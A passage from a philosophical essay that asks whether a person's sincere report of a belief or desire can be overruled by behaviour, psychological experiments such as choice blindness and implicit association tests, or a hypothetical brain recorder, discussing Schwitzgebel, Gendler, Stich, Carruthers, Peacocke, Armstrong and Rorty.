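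Ana's case depends on details that her friends have not yet collected. Suppose she would defend the bridge at a public meeting and would expect it to pass an inspection, but feels uneasy whenever her children cross it and leaves it out when she gives visitors directions. On Schwitzgebel's view, she would neither simply believe that it is safe nor simply fail to believe it. An experiment that revealed her unease would show that her sincere report was not quite true, but the argument's conclusion rules out only an experiment that shows the report to be false. Because readiness to call the bridge safe is part of the pattern, her sincere answer would still count towards her believing that it is safe, whatever else the experiment revealed.

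Some departures from the pattern do not matter. For example, a skater who believes the ice is thin may say nothing because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. Schwitzgebel adds that such excuses must have a limit, because an attribution that survived every kind of contrary conduct would be useless for prediction. He admits that the limit is hard to locate.

Another difficulty is that beliefs and behaviour may rarely match closely in anyone. According to *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (2025), the correlation between them is generally below 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If belief required a close match, far fewer people might count as full believers than is usually supposed. But a weak correlation is not surprising for some beliefs, since it is unclear what anyone would do differently because they believed that magnolias are white. The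 same paper proposes that beliefs affect behaviour when people draw a conclusion from them about what to do. If this is right, some people who do not act on a belief may never have drawn that conclusion. This explanation hardly fits Ana, since she chooses a route every day.

The story of Don concerned only belief, so it doesn't show whether people would also take Ana's word that she wants to move abroad. People often say, "If you really wanted to go, you would have applied for something by now," which suggests that they give conduct some weight. But they may mean only that Ana's desire is weak. Because desires vary in strength, her friends can say that she wants to go a little, so they have less need for an in-between verdict.

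Such a verdict may still suit some of what people say they care about. Schwitzgebel says he values his family above his work, but he leaves home early, returns late and is more elated by his own growing prestige than by his son's successes at school. He answers "kind of" to the question of whether he really believes that family is more important.

### Aliefs and self-deception

On Gendler's account, Ana's report could be true even though she takes detours. Gendler holds that a state other than belief, which she calls an alief, produces many automatic reactions. In one of her examples, a hiker on a transparent but sturdy ledge over the Grand Canyon trembles, though he sincerely denies that he is afraid. An alief that he is in danger can make him tremble even while he believes that the ledge will hold. Gendler gives a similar explanation for people who sincerely profess racial equality but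 whose quick responses in laboratory tests suggest otherwise. Similarly, Ana might believe that the bridge is safe and have an alief that it is dangerous.

Gendler sides with the speaker for a reason other than premise 2. She thinks that beliefs respond to evidence, whereas aliefs change only as habits change. On this view, Ana's word is a good sign of her belief if her opinion of the bridge would change with the evidence. Friends could test this by showing her a worrying inspection report. If she still called the bridge safe without giving any reason to doubt the report, then by Gendler's standard, that would count against treating her statement as an expression of belief.

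Schwitzgebel doubts that the two kinds of state are so distinct. Someone who starts parking in a new place may immediately start walking the right way after work without thinking about it, so automatic behaviour can respond to evidence. And Juliet's opinion about race is tied to her politics, so she might be very slow to give it up if the evidence turned against it.

But he agrees with Gendler that a man who trembles on a glass floor still believes it will hold him. Only a narrow range of the man's reactions departs from the pattern, whereas Juliet's departures are broad and include many of her judgements about particular people. If Ana merely sweats at the sight of the bridge, she is like the man on the glass floor, and her psychologist's device has detected nothing that counts against her belief. If she also leaves the bridge out of her directions and worries about her children, she is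 more like Juliet.

Aliefs may be unnecessary. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, argues that philosophers already distinguish a conscious judgement from a standing belief that someone has not put into words. If Ana judges that the bridge is safe but has a standing belief that it isn't, these categories can explain both what she says and what she does. Premise 2 is harder to defend on this account than on Gendler's, because Ana's sincere answer expresses her judgement but not her standing belief.

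Philosophers disagree about self-deception in much the same way. Suppose a jealous wife sincerely says her husband is faithful but searches his belongings. On Davidson's account, she would have two contradictory beliefs, which she keeps apart. Kent Bach would say that she thinks her husband is faithful but believes he is not. Eric Funkhouser's account is closer to the in-between view, which Schwitzgebel also favours here.

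Don seems to gain nothing from his delusion, but the wife has a reason to avoid the truth, and this may affect what others think she believes. Under the rule Rose and colleagues proposed, anyone who accepts that she is sincere should disregard the searches and say she believes her husband is faithful. Many people would probably say that deep down she knows he isn't. If so, the rule holds only when hearers see no motive for the speaker to deceive herself. Ana may have such a motive if, for example, she would be ashamed to be afraid of a bridge.

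### Whether practice can settle what belief is

One answer is that ordinary practice must settle whether sincere words outrank conduct, because "belief" is an everyday word that gets its meaning only from its use. Rose and colleagues reasoned this way in 2014 when they urged theorists to revise their views about what a typical belief is like. A defender of premise 2 can use the same reasoning against psychologists who go by conduct. If most people go by a sincere speaker's words to decide what the speaker believes, a researcher who goes by conduct has introduced a rival criterion.

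However, anyone who appeals to practice has to accept all of it. When Don called Katherine an impostor only once, people did not believe him, and even when he said it daily, they thought he also believed she was his wife. Their practice supports only the looser reading of premise 2, which allows an experiment to give us a reason to set aside what a speaker says.

The opposite answer is that philosophers and scientists may improve on ordinary practice. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel describes his theory as an "explication", the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a somewhat confused notion with a similar one that is clearer and more useful. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that the most useful notion of belief makes demands on conduct. If people could count as believing in equality merely by sincerely professing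 it, they would have less reason to examine how they treat others. Rose and colleagues accept that such projects are legitimate and say that their own results do not count against them.

This answer seems to concede premise 4 to the defender. If Schwitzgebel recommends a new notion of belief, an experiment that uses it may show that Ana lacks a belief in his sense but has it in the ordinary sense. His best reply is that the ordinary notion already includes both words and conduct. Someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can fairly say that she believes in racial equality, and a black student advising another about taking her class can fairly say that she does not. In a blog post, *Two Roles for Belief Attribution* (2017), Schwitzgebel writes that when the two roles conflict, "something has to give". Anyone who then chooses between words and conduct, including a defender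 who chooses words, changes part of the ordinary practice.

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, thinks each answer is right about a different thing. Curry argues that the colours people see depend on perceivers as well as on surfaces, so measuring how a surface reflects light does not measure its visible colour. Similarly, the beliefs people attribute to one another depend partly on who attributes them. Cognitive scientists may also use "belief" for a brain state that helps to produce behaviour. Ordinary practice helps to fix what counts as a belief in the everyday sense, but scientists cannot learn from it which brain states they will find.

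If Curry is right, a brain scan alone could not show that Ana lacks the everyday belief that the bridge is safe. But premise 2 would still not follow, because Curry thinks this belief consists in dispositions to act, react, think and feel, as other people interpret them. A neighbour who wonders whether Ana will sign a petition to close the bridge should go by what she says. If he is waiting for her to pick him up from the far bank, he should go by the detours she takes. He might say "She thinks it's safe" in the first case and "She doesn't really think it's safe" in the second, and his listeners would understand him both times.

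## Experiments that compare people's reports with other measures

Ana's neighbour came across the conflict between her words and her driving by accident. Since the 1970s, psychologists have set up such conflicts on purpose. The results, which philosophers often cite as evidence that people do not know their own minds, contradict different kinds of statement. Ana might say that she wants to move abroad, that her reason is the schools in Lisbon, and that her sister's emigration did not influence her. The first statement reports an attitude, the second gives a reason and the third denies a cause. Premise 2 makes her sincere word the criterion only for what she believes or wants, so a mistake about her sister's influence would not count against the premise.

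### What caused a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which interviewers, claiming to carry out a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical and lay in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

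The two psychologists discovered this effect by accident, after they tried and failed to influence people by changing how the garments smelled. They guessed that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in categories such as detergents. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such word pairs, learning the pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all of them remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

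Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about causes much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. They had 152 students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's filthy crib. The description made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the description predicted almost exactly the same effect.

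The two authors admitted several weaknesses. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. A shopper who denied the influence of position may have wanted to avoid looking foolish, and a student who mentioned the box may have been right that it mattered more than the word pair. Critics added that the authors never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that its participants did have some access to them. More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people choosing between options with several attributes could say fairly accurately how much weight they had given each. Wilson conceded in 2002, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that people have privileged access to the causes of a response when those causes are conscious. People can be confident and wrong about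 why they chose something, but nobody has shown that they usually are.

None of this counts directly against what people say they believe or want. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that nearly everyone would agree that a person knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment does not even discredit introspection of the process of deciding, because researchers asked about the causes of that process and mistook reasoning and recollection for introspection.

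A shopper who says "This pair is the best quality" is assenting to a claim about stockings, and can believe it even though it was false. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, argues that the shoppers' words conflicted with their conduct, because they said the stockings differed but, by picking the pair on the right, behaved as if they thought the pairs were the same. This is unconvincing, since someone who thought the right-hand pair was the best would pick it too.

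A defender of self-report can also use Wittgenstein's distinction between reasons and causes to uphold the reasons the shoppers gave. If a shopper says she chose a pair for its fine knit, the knit was her reason because she accepts it as her reason, and the pair's position was only a cause. But reasons in this sense need not influence what anyone does. The shopper would probably have praised the knit of whichever pair lay on the right, so a shopkeeper could expect to sell more of one brand by moving it to the right than by improving its knit.

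### Defending a choice that one did not make

*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) complained that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson but had no experimental programme continuing their work. It offered the group's own studies of what they called choice blindness. The first, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. An experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

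*Thinking and Intelligence*, a psychology textbook from the University of Central Florida, reports that the 120 students who took part noticed 13 per cent of the switches immediately and later voiced some suspicion about roughly another 10 per cent. In the remaining cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a dissertation from Lund University, reports similar results for the taste and smell of two consumer products, where people detected no more than a third of the switches.

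Members of the same group then applied the method to opinions. In a 2012 study, people filled in a paper survey on moral questions, and the researchers used a trick with the paper to reverse the meaning of two statements the participants had answered. When they reviewed their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. In another study, during a Swedish general election, the researchers altered people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Participants noticed at most 22 per cent of the alterations, and 92 per cent accepted a total score that put them on the opposing side. Afterwards, as many as 48 per cent were willing to consider changing coalition, compared with no more than 10 per cent in ordinary polls.

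Many laboratories have since found that people often do not comment on a switch, but it is less clear that they fail to notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a screen. In eight of the 30 trials, the computer showed them the picture they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. They objected on 56 per cent of these trials. After the researchers revealed that some pictures had been switched, however, participants correctly identified 84 per cent of the switches. Ten people had never objected, but on average they identified nearly seven of the eight. Nine of these ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

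Pupils tend to widen when a person is surprised. In this experiment, they widened more after switches than after correct pictures, even when the participant did not object. The researchers concluded that people often notice the switch and keep quiet. Their second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces, supports this less clearly. Participants objected to 60 per cent of the switches but later identified only 43 per cent, and they reported about a quarter of the switches neither at the time nor later. Their pupils widened on those trials too, but pupil size alone cannot show whether they noticed the switch and forgot it, or whether their brains registered a mismatch of which they were never aware.

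These experiments also made the switches easier to notice than the original study did. People saw more of them, had five seconds to look before they spoke, and were not handed the photograph by a conjuror. Other evidence about why people stay silent is mixed. Across three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable. But a 2024 comparison of autistic and non-autistic participants found no sign that social expectations affected the result.

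If a participant noticed the switch and played along, her explanation was not sincere, so it is not evidence about whether sincere reports can be wrong. If she did not notice, she was wrong about her reason. For example, if she says she chose a woman for her earrings, but the woman she actually chose wore none, the earrings cannot have been her reason.

It is harder to say whether she was also wrong about an attitude. Suppose a voter opposes a petrol tax, then sincerely supports it a few minutes later after being shown a doctored form. A defender of premise 2 can say that both reports were true when the voter gave them, because she changed her mind in between. Later experiments give this some support, since they found that people came to prefer the option they wrongly thought they had chosen. But if she did change her mind, her first opinion lasted only until she was shown the doctored form,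 and a pollster wants to know what she will still think on polling day.

She would also have to change her mind without noticing, since she takes the doctored form to record what she thought all along. This is possible. As Nisbett and Wilson recount, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which shifted those opinions towards the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students described their new opinions. The theory behind such experiments predicts that opinions will shift further when people feel free to refuse the task. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated the essay experiment and found no such difference. But Bem and McConnell's finding about memory does not depend on what caused the shift.

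Alternatively, the voter may never have had a settled opinion about petrol tax. This seems the most natural description of many such cases. The Tübingen researchers who measured pupils found that people objected less often when a switched choice was one they had felt unsure about. But a strict defender of premise 2 cannot accept this description, because if the voter had no opinion, her first answer was sincere and yet reported a belief she did not have.

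### Conduct that changes when the report does not

In a study by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes watched slides while listening to sounds they believed were their own heartbeats. The beat quickened when the word "shock" appeared, just before an electric shock, but stayed steady during pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew the sounds were meaningless. However, they did not report being any less frightened of snakes.

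Nisbett and Wilson reviewed studies of this kind and found that in most of them, behavior or bodily reactions changed without a significant change in what people reported. They wrote to the investigators to ask how strongly participants' reports had correlated with their behavior. Only three still had the data to answer, and in each case the correlation was close to zero.

These results concern the attitude itself, so they threaten premise 2 more than the stocking results do. Their obvious weakness is that two small groups may really differ even when their answers do not differ significantly, because the question was too crude to detect the difference. A defender can also accept what the participants said. Someone who is as frightened of a snake as ever may still approach it because she is braver or more eager to please the experimenter. But the two groups differed only in what they believed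 about some recorded sounds, so the defender must explain why hearing a steady heartbeat would make a frightened person braver without making her less afraid.

Timothy Wilson, Jay Hull and Jim Johnson (1981) tried to influence self-reports and behavior separately. They persuaded students to visit nursing home residents, making the pressure to agree obvious to only some of them. Someone else then asked the students to help former mental patients. Students who had agreed to the visit without obvious pressure volunteered more readily, presumably because they had come to see themselves as helpful people. The researchers also asked half of the students to list their reasons for agreeing to the visit. Listing reasons affected how helpful the students said they were but not how readily they volunteered.

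If asking for reasons changes what people say but not what they do, that is more informative than a mere mismatch, because it means their reports and conduct may have partly different causes. An interviewer who asks "Why?" may also change the answer she is trying to record. Wilson and Dolores Kraft (1993) later found that people who repeatedly analysed their reasons for feeling as they did about a romantic partner changed the attitudes they reported.

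The students in the nursing-home experiment were rating a character trait, which is not quite the same as reporting a desire. But a helpful person is largely someone who wants to help, so a defender of premise 2 needs to account for their ratings. She could say that the students who listed reasons acquired a different desire, just as they reported, and that volunteering depended on something else, such as a tendency to agree again after agreeing once. She would then have to accept that their desire to help had no detectable effect on whether they helped. This experiment was modest in scale and is not enough on its own to justify that conclusion. It matters mainly because of the theory that Stich built on it.

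### Reaction times and sincere answers

In an implicit association test, a person sorts words and faces as quickly as she can by pressing one of two keys. In the best-known version, she first uses one key for European American faces and pleasant words such as "joy", and the other for African American faces and unpleasant words such as "horrible". She then repeats the task with the two groups of faces switched. Most participants are slower when African American faces share a key with pleasant words, and many of them say, when asked anonymously, that they like both groups equally.

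Jenson thinks such results show that psychology should do without belief. He compares belief with molecules. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared 13 ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. They gave practically the same answer, which convinced sceptics that molecules were real. Jenson argues that if several supposedly good ways of detecting a thing give wildly different results, and nobody can explain the differences away, we have reason to think the thing does not exist. He thinks this is true of self-report and reaction times as ways of detecting belief.

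His own figures suggest a milder disagreement. In the large set of internet data he cites, the average preference for white people had an effect size of 0.80 on the implicit tests and 0.31 in self-reports, so the two measures pointed in the same direction and differed only in degree. It is also unclear whether the tests detect beliefs at all. A person may be quick to associate a group with unpleasant words because she has heard others do so all her life. Jenson replies that racist feelings usually rest on racist beliefs, such as beliefs about intelligence or crime. That may often be true, but the reaction times do not show which beliefs a participant has, if any.

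There would be more reason to trust an implicit test over what people say if the test predicted what they do. In 2009, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues combined the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between test scores and behaviour. Self-reports had a higher average correlation with behaviour, 0.36, but predicted behaviour towards black people less well than the tests did. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 for tests about race. In 2019, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues reviewed more than 200 reports and found a correlation of about 0.10, with large differences between studies. A correlation of 0.10 means that the scores account for about 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Correlations this low don't justify a psychologist in telling an individual participant that she is wrong about whom she likes.

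Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their scores on five tests about different social groups before taking the tests. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, and not just because participants knew how people in general respond. Yet the same people's ordinary statements about how much they liked each group matched their scores poorly.

So someone can sincerely say that she likes two groups equally and correctly predict that she will be slower to pair one of them with pleasant words. The two statements are consistent, just as Ana could consistently call the bridge safe and predict that a photograph of it would make her sweat. A defender of self-report can say that the test measures quick associations, or what Gendler calls aliefs, and that a person's considered attitude is whatever she says it is. Jenson objects that beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour, so if aliefs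 explain what people do, they are better candidates for the real beliefs. But implicit tests explain very little of what people do, which weakens his objection.

Jenson's case is stronger when the conduct is deliberate. He cites experiments by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which people refused to put on a sweater after hearing that it had belonged to Adolf Hitler, even if it had been washed, and were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces. Most participants would deny believing that evil can pass through wool. Jenson grants that the fudge might disgust anyone, but he thinks an ordinary sweater would disgust only someone who believed at some level that Hitler had contaminated it. This inference is too hasty, because a widow may be unable to wear the coat her husband died in even though she doesn't think it could harm her. A defender of self-report can therefore accept what people say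 about their beliefs here with little difficulty.

### Stich on separate systems

Partly because of Wilson's experiments, Stich considered in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) what would happen to belief if speech and other conduct came from separate systems. In everyday thinking, a single state leads Ana to say that a bridge is safe and, given what she wants, to drive across it. Suppose instead that her brain has one store of information for speech and another for everything else. Stich argued that when the stores disagree, nothing determines which of them contains her real belief, and that even when they agree, neither contains a state that does everything a belief is supposed to do. He was inclined to say that if the brain works this way, there are no beliefs.

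Premise 2 would refute him immediately. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out in *What is folk psychology?* that people sincerely claim to believe things all the time, so if a sincere claim guaranteed the belief, beliefs would have to exist. They answer this argument with a story by the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In the story, a genius called Jones lives among people who have no words for thoughts. He proposes that when someone acts intelligently in silence, something like speech is going on inside them. Jones teaches his neighbours this theory, and by praising and correcting them he trains them to report their own thoughts without first observing their behaviour. Their reports become quick, sincere and reasonably reliable by the standards of the theory. But if a better theory replaced Jones's, all their reports might turn out to be false.

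A medieval patient could have learned to say "My humours are out of balance" whenever he felt feverish, as promptly as we say that we have a headache, but his sincerity would not have made the humours exist. Stich and Ravenscroft concede that nobody explicitly teaches children a theory of mind, but they suggest that people might have one without being able to state it. They also argue that "folk psychology" has several meanings, and that on some of them it makes no claims and so cannot be false. A defender of premise 2 would prefer one of those meanings and say that "believe" was never a name for a hidden cause, whereas "humours" referred to fluids that a surgeon could look for.

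Even if Stich is right about what would follow from separate stores, the evidence for them is weak. Two measures of one state can react differently because other things also influence each measure. How helpful a student calls herself depends on what she compares herself with, and whether she volunteers depends on what else she has to do that week. Words and conduct also usually agree on ordinary matters. Someone who says that the shop shuts at six will hurry if she needs milk at ten to six. If speech and conduct relied on separate stores, the stores would have to exchange information constantly to explain this agreement, and it would then be unclear in what sense they were separate.

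Finding two stores also wouldn't clearly show that nobody believes anything. Psychologists have found that some patients with amnesia improve at a skill over several days without remembering practising it. They concluded that memory involves several systems, not that nobody remembers anything. If a belief is a pattern in what someone says, does and feels, two systems working together could produce that pattern just as one could. If the systems conflicted, Schwitzgebel could say that the person was in between believing and not believing. Stich's conclusion follows only if a belief has to be a single inner state that produces both speech and action.

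A defender of self-report could accept Stich's two stores and say that beliefs are the contents of the speech store. Ana would then believe the bridge is safe, and something other than a belief would make her take the river road. This keeps premise 2, but it means that people who want to predict how someone will travel, vote or spend money should often ignore that person's beliefs. Jenson's proposal would require the defender to give up less. He wants to remove belief only from cognitive science, so he could let Ana's friends go on using the word as they always have.

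### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

Carruthers accepts that people have beliefs, but he thinks they learn about their own with the same faculty that they use on other people. Rimkevičius (2019) defends and explains this theory in *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will*. On this theory, the faculty evolved for understanding others and has access only to sensory information, which includes sights, sounds, inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. People must therefore work out most attitudes, including their own, by interpreting this information. For example, when Ana says she has just decided to take the river road, the theory holds that she has inferred the decision from such clues, although it seems to her that she simply knows it.

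Nisbett and Wilson thought that people interpret themselves when they explain their behaviour, but not when they report their evaluations and plans. Carruthers thinks that people also interpret themselves when they report their judgements and decisions. In his view, self-attribution is not very reliable, and nobody has settled whether people are better at it than at attributing attitudes to others. He also thinks that other people may challenge what a speaker says about her attitudes, and that the only reason they rarely do is that everyone assumes minds are transparent to their owners.

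The theory's most distinctive prediction is that someone who gets misleading sensory evidence about her own attitude will attribute the wrong attitude to herself, just as a misled observer would. Choice blindness seems to fit this prediction. A participant sees a photograph in her hand, hears the experimenter call it her choice, and infers that she prefers that face. The "Tide" and stockings experiments fit as well, since people in them gave the kind of explanation an observer would have given.

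But Carruthers's rivals can explain these results too. Those who believe in an inner scanner can say that people fall back on interpretation when the scanner detects nothing. It might detect a present desire but miss the cause of a choice or a slight preference that has already faded. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to mislead people about a definite attitude they have at that moment, and none of the experiments with stockings, detergents or faces clearly did so. The photograph experiment in Tübingen may seem to count against Carruthers, since most participants knew what they had chosen despite misleading evidence on the screen. He could reply that they remembered seeing one picture and pressing a key for it, and that such memories are sensory evidence. That is a fair reply, but if his theory fits both the people who were fooled and the people who were not, neither result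 supports it much.

Both sides can also explain Hahn's finding. People who predict their own test scores may have direct access to their attitudes, or they may picture each group, notice a twinge of discomfort and infer their attitude from it. Carruthers makes other predictions that are harder to derive from rival theories. For instance, he predicts that children become able to attribute an attitude to themselves at the same age as they become able to attribute it to others, and that damage that impairs one ability also impairs the other. Rimkevičius thinks the evidence as a whole favours Carruthers's theory, but lists more than two dozen authors who have criticised it.

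Even if Carruthers is right, a defender of premise 2 can reply that his theory explains how people arrive at their reports, whereas the premise is about what makes the reports true. Katherine interpreted herself and concluded that she wanted a second child. If she then tells her husband, starts choosing names and would feel inconsistent if she dropped the subject, her conclusion has helped to create the desire it describes. Her husband might have reached the same conclusion earlier, using the same faculty and better evidence, but his saying so would not have committed her to anything.

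This reply has two problems. First, if a person's interpretation of herself makes it true that she has a desire, then anyone who can manipulate the evidence can give her desires, as Freud's critics feared analysts did. Second, the reply cannot account for what Katherine would most naturally say next, that she had wanted another child for months before she realised it. Her husband may be better placed than she is to judge whether she had.

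## Whether a measurement can correct a sincere speaker without absurdity

Suppose neuroscientists build a brain recorder that detects beliefs. They test it by asking 1,000 drivers whether a bridge is safe, and its readings match the sincere answers of 980. In most of the other 20 cases, the driver's later behavior fits the reading better than it fits the answer. Ana puts the recorder on and says that the new bridge is safe, but the screen shows that she does not believe it.

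A defender of Ana's word could argue that accepting this verdict leads to absurdity. Ana would have to say something nobody can sensibly say. Her friends could not tell whether she was mistaken about her own mind or had misunderstood a word. And if the recording could correct her, perhaps recordings could correct everyone, and most people would be wrong about most of what they think.

### "It is safe, but I do not believe that it is"

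If Ana accepts the verdict and still thinks that the bridge is safe, she seems to have to say, "The bridge is safe, but I do not believe that it is." Falvey explained this Moorean absurdity as making a commitment and then withdrawing it. But her brother can say, "The bridge is safe, but Ana does not believe that it is," and next year she could say, "It was safe, but I did not believe it." Neither remark is odd, and both describe the same situation as her own sentence. So the situation is possible, and the oddness comes from Ana describing it herself while she is in it.

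Antonia Peacocke (2018) points out in *Knowing Yourself is Something You Do* that such sentences are as absurd to judge true as they are to assert, so a speaker would not avoid the absurdity by keeping quiet.

1. Suppose Ana believes that the bridge is safe and that she does not believe it is safe.
2. Anyone who believes two things together believes each of them, so Ana believes that the bridge is safe.
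3. The second half of what she believes is therefore false.

What Ana believes in step 1 could be true of her at some time, but never at a time when she believes it.

This reasoning does not establish whether Ana or the recorder is right. A defender might think it refutes the recorder, since Ana cannot accept both its verdict and the safety of the bridge without making the verdict false. But step 1 assumes that Ana believes the bridge is safe when she says so, and the verdict is that she doesn't. If the verdict is correct, she says "The bridge is safe" in good faith but lacks the belief, so step 1 does not describe her.

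A person cannot truthfully report some other facts about herself either. A patient who clearly said "I am unconscious" would show that he was conscious, but a nurse can learn from a monitor that a patient is unconscious. Ana's position is more uncomfortable because she is awake and can study the evidence. She may have good reason to trust both the bridge inspectors and the recorder, yet she cannot coherently accept both the inspectors' report and the recorder's verdict. Her problem is what to think next. She could doubt the recorder, reread the inspection report, or treat the verdict as a diagnosis, as Marcus and Schwenkler's patient treats what his therapist tells him.

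The recorder might instead show that Ana believes the bridge is *unsafe*. Then she would have to say, "The bridge is safe, but I believe that it is not," which Peacocke lists as a separate form of the absurdity. Believing this sentence would not make it false. It would be true if Ana had two contradictory beliefs, which Davidson thought possible and Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can fully have.

On Peacocke's explanation of the absurdity, when Ana considers the question and judges that the bridge is safe, she can ascribe that belief to herself in the same mental act. If so, the second half of her sentence denies that she has the belief she just ascribed to herself in the first. This would help the defender if people always knew what they were doing when they judged something, but Peacocke does not claim that. In one of her examples, the thought "my son will never be good at math" pops into a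 parent's head. The parent wonders whether she believes it or was only entertaining the possibility, and Peacocke thinks she may have judged it to be true without knowing that she did.

Peacocke also looked for similar absurdities about intention. She examined five kinds of candidate and concluded that none has all the important features of the sentences about belief. Desire seems to have no such absurdities either, because no statement about the world expresses a desire the way assent expresses a belief. "Moving abroad would be a good thing, but I don't want to" is an ordinary remark. "If only I lived in Lisbon! But I don't want to live there" is odder, because the speaker expresses a longing and then denies it. However, an exclamation is neither true nor false, so this is not a statement that could be true even though nobody can sensibly make it.

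Ana could therefore accept a verdict about her desire with little strain. People say "I thought I wanted to move abroad, but apparently I don't" after visiting the place they had dreamed of. Even if Moorean absurdity protected beliefs from correction, a defender of premise 2 would need another argument for desires.

### Armstrong on distinct states

Ana's odd sentence can be true while she sincerely calls the bridge safe only if what she thinks about her own mind can differ from what is in it. Armstrong argued that it can in "Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?" (1963) and again in a 1968 book. As Barz summarises the argument, a mental state is distinct from the belief that one is in it, so either can occur without the other. Ana could have the belief about the bridge without knowing it, or think she has it when she does not.

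Distinct things may not always be able to occur separately. A father and his child are two people, but there cannot be a father without a child. Armstrong could reply that the man might have existed without the child, although he would not then have been a father. A defender of premise 2 can argue in the same way that the state that makes Ana say "I believe it is safe" could perhaps occur without any belief about the bridge, but would not then count as a belief that she believes the bridge is safe.

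Shoemaker objected at an earlier step, because he denied that the two states are distinct. *Introspection and Distinctness* describes how Armstrong used their distinctness to argue for his inner scanner and against infallibility, and how Shoemaker used his denial to argue against the scanner. So Armstrong's argument will not persuade anyone who agrees with Shoemaker about what beliefs are.

But someone can reach Armstrong's conclusion without his premise. For Schwitzgebel, readiness to say "I believe that the bridge is safe" is part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up the belief, so the belief and the report are not wholly distinct. Even so, Ana might still be ready to say the words after losing nearly all the other dispositions in the pattern.

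Armstrong also argued from the time it takes to say "I am in pain now." When the speaker begins, she can be certain only of that instant, because the pain might stop before she finishes. When she reaches the last word, she has to remember how she felt at the first. Armstrong asked what period "now" refers to if the speaker cannot be wrong. The argument matters less for beliefs, which usually last longer than it takes to report them. But premise 2 covers only present attitudes, because memory can fail, and Armstrong's argument suggests that even a short report depends a little on memory.

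### Jones and the encephalograph

Even if Ana can be wrong about her own mind, her friends may be unable to tell such a mistake from a misuse of words. Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly in relation to pain. Baier held that a mistake about one's own pain is inconceivable, and Malcolm agreed. According to *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility* (Tortoreto, 2024), Malcolm thought the ordinary use of "pain" lets other people doubt whether he is in pain but does not let him doubt it.

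Rorty tested this idea in 1965 with a story set far in the future. Scientists have found that the same brain process accompanies pain in everyone, and doctors relieve pain only by acting directly on the brain. A man called Jones thinks he has no pain, but an encephalograph shows that the process has occurred. Jones is watching the machine himself and wants to know whether he is mistaken, so there is no reason to suspect him of lying. Rorty thinks Jones would first suspect that he does not use "pain" as other people do.

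Jones looks for a way to check. When something freezes, pricks or strikes him, he winces and thinks he is in pain. When something burns him, he winces and the encephalograph indicates pain, but he thinks he feels none. His friends explain that people also use "pain" for what they feel when they are burned. Jones then agrees that he feels something, but insists that it is quite different from what he feels from a prick. Perhaps he never learned to use the word properly, or perhaps burns give him an unusual sensation that he is describing correctly. Rorty compares him to a man who uses "blue" normally except that he denies blue is a colour, because it is so different from red and yellow.

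Rorty argued that only a convention could settle the matter. People could agree that anyone who winces from a burn but sincerely denies being in pain does not understand the word "pain". They could then say that nobody who understands the word is ever wrong about his own pain, but they would also have a public test for dismissing a sincere report. Without such a convention, they could never rule out that the speaker does not know what pain is, which Rorty thought much more likely than all of physiology being wrong. In either case, other people could dismiss the speaker's report, so calling him infallible would be an "empty compliment".

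This is a good reply to Baier, who needed mistakes about pain to be impossible in a way that would keep others from overruling the speaker. But Rorty's argument also limits what the scientists can claim. If nobody can distinguish a mistake from a misuse of the word, they can say only that they have decided to disregard Jones, not that they have caught him in a mistake. Rorty would accept this, since he thought that asking whether Jones knows which sensations are pains, or whether he is a good judge of his own pain, amounts to asking whether to disregard his reports. A defender of premise 4 could reply that people who disregard sincere reports of pain are no longer talking about pain.

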